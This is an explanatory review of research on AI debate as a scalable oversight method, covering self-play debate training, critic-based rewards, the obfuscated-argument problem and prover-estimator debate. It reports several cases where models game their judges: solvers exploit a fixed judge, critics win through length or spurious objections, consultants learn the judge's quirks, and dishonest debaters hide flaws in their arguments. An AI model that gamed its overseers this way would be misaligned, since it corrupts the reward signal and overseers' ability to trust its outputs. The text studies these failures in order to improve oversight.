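In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models with both kinds of reward, using multiple-choice questions about short stories. The provers could read the story, but the judge saw only the quotations the provers selected. In each debate, one prover defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

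The provers were versions of Llama3-8B first trained on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then wrote pairs of speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident at the end. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judgements of earlier debates and consultancies, but never on the new provers' speeches. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

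Over the final round of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
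| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from the judge seeing both sides. Replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate when debates ended before either prover could answer the other. This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, in which provers help the judge by exposing each other's errors.

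The judge's weights stayed fixed, so the 4-point gain must have come from more useful speeches. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated earlier ones. Debaters' success with the judge they trained against had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained against.

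Debate training therefore gave the judge better evidence but did not make it a better verifier. Without a debate, the same judge would be no more reliable at assessing a solution than before. The experiment also relied on known answers to guarantee that one of the two answers in each debate was right. On an open problem, both provers might defend wrong answers, and a judge who can only choose between them could not reject both.

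### Debate as a reward for solving problems

Kenton and colleagues let the prover write its own answer. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It was given the whole problem, the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called its answer right, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

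With this reward, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. It peaked at 72.6% when the same judge worked without a critic, and at 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of true labels.

The more useful result was that accuracy lasted longer with a critic. Without one, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. This matters because developers without labels cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Slower training may explain part of the difference, as the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic.

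The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping criticisms at 150 words, but the cap also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They could recognise the problem because they knew the answers. On an unlabelled task, a critic that nearly always wins might be fooling the judge or correctly criticising a solver that is nearly always wrong.

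*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The paper calls debate training promising but says that preventing this kind of exploitation is an open challenge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a critic helps, without training any models. They compared debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of models, each with a stronger prover and a weaker judge. In three of the pairs, debate made the judge considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones and lowered its false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, debate made no difference.

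In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and suggest testing for both conditions before using debate. But measuring whether the critic is better than the judge requires labels, so developers would again have to test on one set of problems and hope the result holds on another.

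### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a capable critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-argument problem in *Debate update*. They found it in debates between people about physics questions, where a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it is and support this with two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, so a judge who follows a single branch to the end will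 almost always find a true claim there.

An honest argument can look much the same. The proof that the quick test works is long, and the dishonest debater can claim it contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano admit that in this example the honest debater could probably explain why factoring is harder than checking the proof. They found no similar way to tell the physics arguments apart.

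Their method for building these arguments is fairly general. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that supports the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for this subclaim, then repeats the process. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so questioning it may not reveal the flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice must then identify where his probabilities are wrong.

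1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. A random draw from it selects one set of answers, and a fixed rule determines what they imply about the current claim.
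4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Let $k$ count down from $d$ to 0 over the rounds. Write $a_k$ for Alice's prediction (1 for too low, −1 for too high, 0 for about right), $m_k$ for the implied answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and $\hat p_k$ for Bob's earlier probability. Alice's reward in each round is

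$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k),$$

and Bob receives $-r_k$. The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. When it is above 1, the stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides its possible smaller factors into four ranges and makes a subclaim for each, saying that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. This is consistent with his original view that the number is not prime, so Alice earns nothing in that round. She can then pick a range and say that 75% is too low. If the next round reveals the truth, she has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defended himself without finding the factor.

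Suppose instead that the number is prime, and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities. His original estimate is completely wrong, but his estimate for each range is off by only 25 percentage points. If he repeats this at every level, his error falls below 0.1 percentage points by the fifth split. Alice can still profit because the stakes quadruple each time his error falls to a quarter of its previous size.

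The stability assumption limits how fast Bob can shrink his error in this way. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The argument about primes has $\rho=4$, because any one of its four subclaims can overturn it. An argument with 100 such subclaims has $\rho=100$. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this has $\rho=4$ however many studies there are.

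### What the guarantee requires

The theorem's completeness half is that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on nearly all problems, whatever Bob does. Its soundness half is that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to at most $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times her accuracy, plus a small error. It follows that in any approximate equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of problems correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

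Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice makes a fragile argument, Bob can still defeat it, so the protocol rejects some true claims instead of accepting false ones.

The conditions for the equilibrium result are demanding. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 on average, which is a weak training signal. A guarantee of 95% accuracy requires that provability and stability each fail on at most about one problem in 400,000. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and for 12 subclaims it includes a factor of about 70 billion. This makes stability harder to achieve, because stability is easiest with many independent pieces of evidence.

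The proof also constructs Bob's strategy from the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. It shows that a suitable strategy exists, but ordinary training would have to find it from the payoffs alone. This limits another attraction of the theory, that developers could judge from Alice's average payoff whether training had succeeded. A high payoff is evidence of accuracy only if Bob is responding almost as well as he can. If Bob is badly trained, Alice may earn just as much with false claims.

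Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments on their post, Barnes praises the technical work but does not think it should change anyone's view of obfuscation much. She says the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, and that the stability assumption excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. Irving agrees that the larger question remains open. He adds that Alice and Bob must have similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could hide flaws from Bob. He says systematic errors in human judgement could also undermine the method.

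### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with this protocol on the kind of reading questions Arnesen and colleagues used. The prover and estimator began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger language models judged the final subclaims in place of humans.

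Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not become steadily more accurate. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusions that gradient-based training cannot learn the behaviour that the game's incentives favour, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received about 20 updates in 100 iterations and hardly moved from its starting point. It therefore cannot have learned much, although they state in the abstract that provers learned to exploit the estimator. They also acknowledge that their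 models were small and their debates shallow, and that they did not measure obfuscation.

The experiment also did not test training without labels. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims, minimizing the squared difference between its probability and the verdict instead of using the zero-sum payoff. An estimator that cannot learn from these labels is unlikely to do better with payoffs alone. They propose first testing whether the larger models' verdicts are reliable, using final subclaims that a program can check. They would then train the estimator on a separate set of subclaims, filtered for coherence, before it faces a prover that is also learning.
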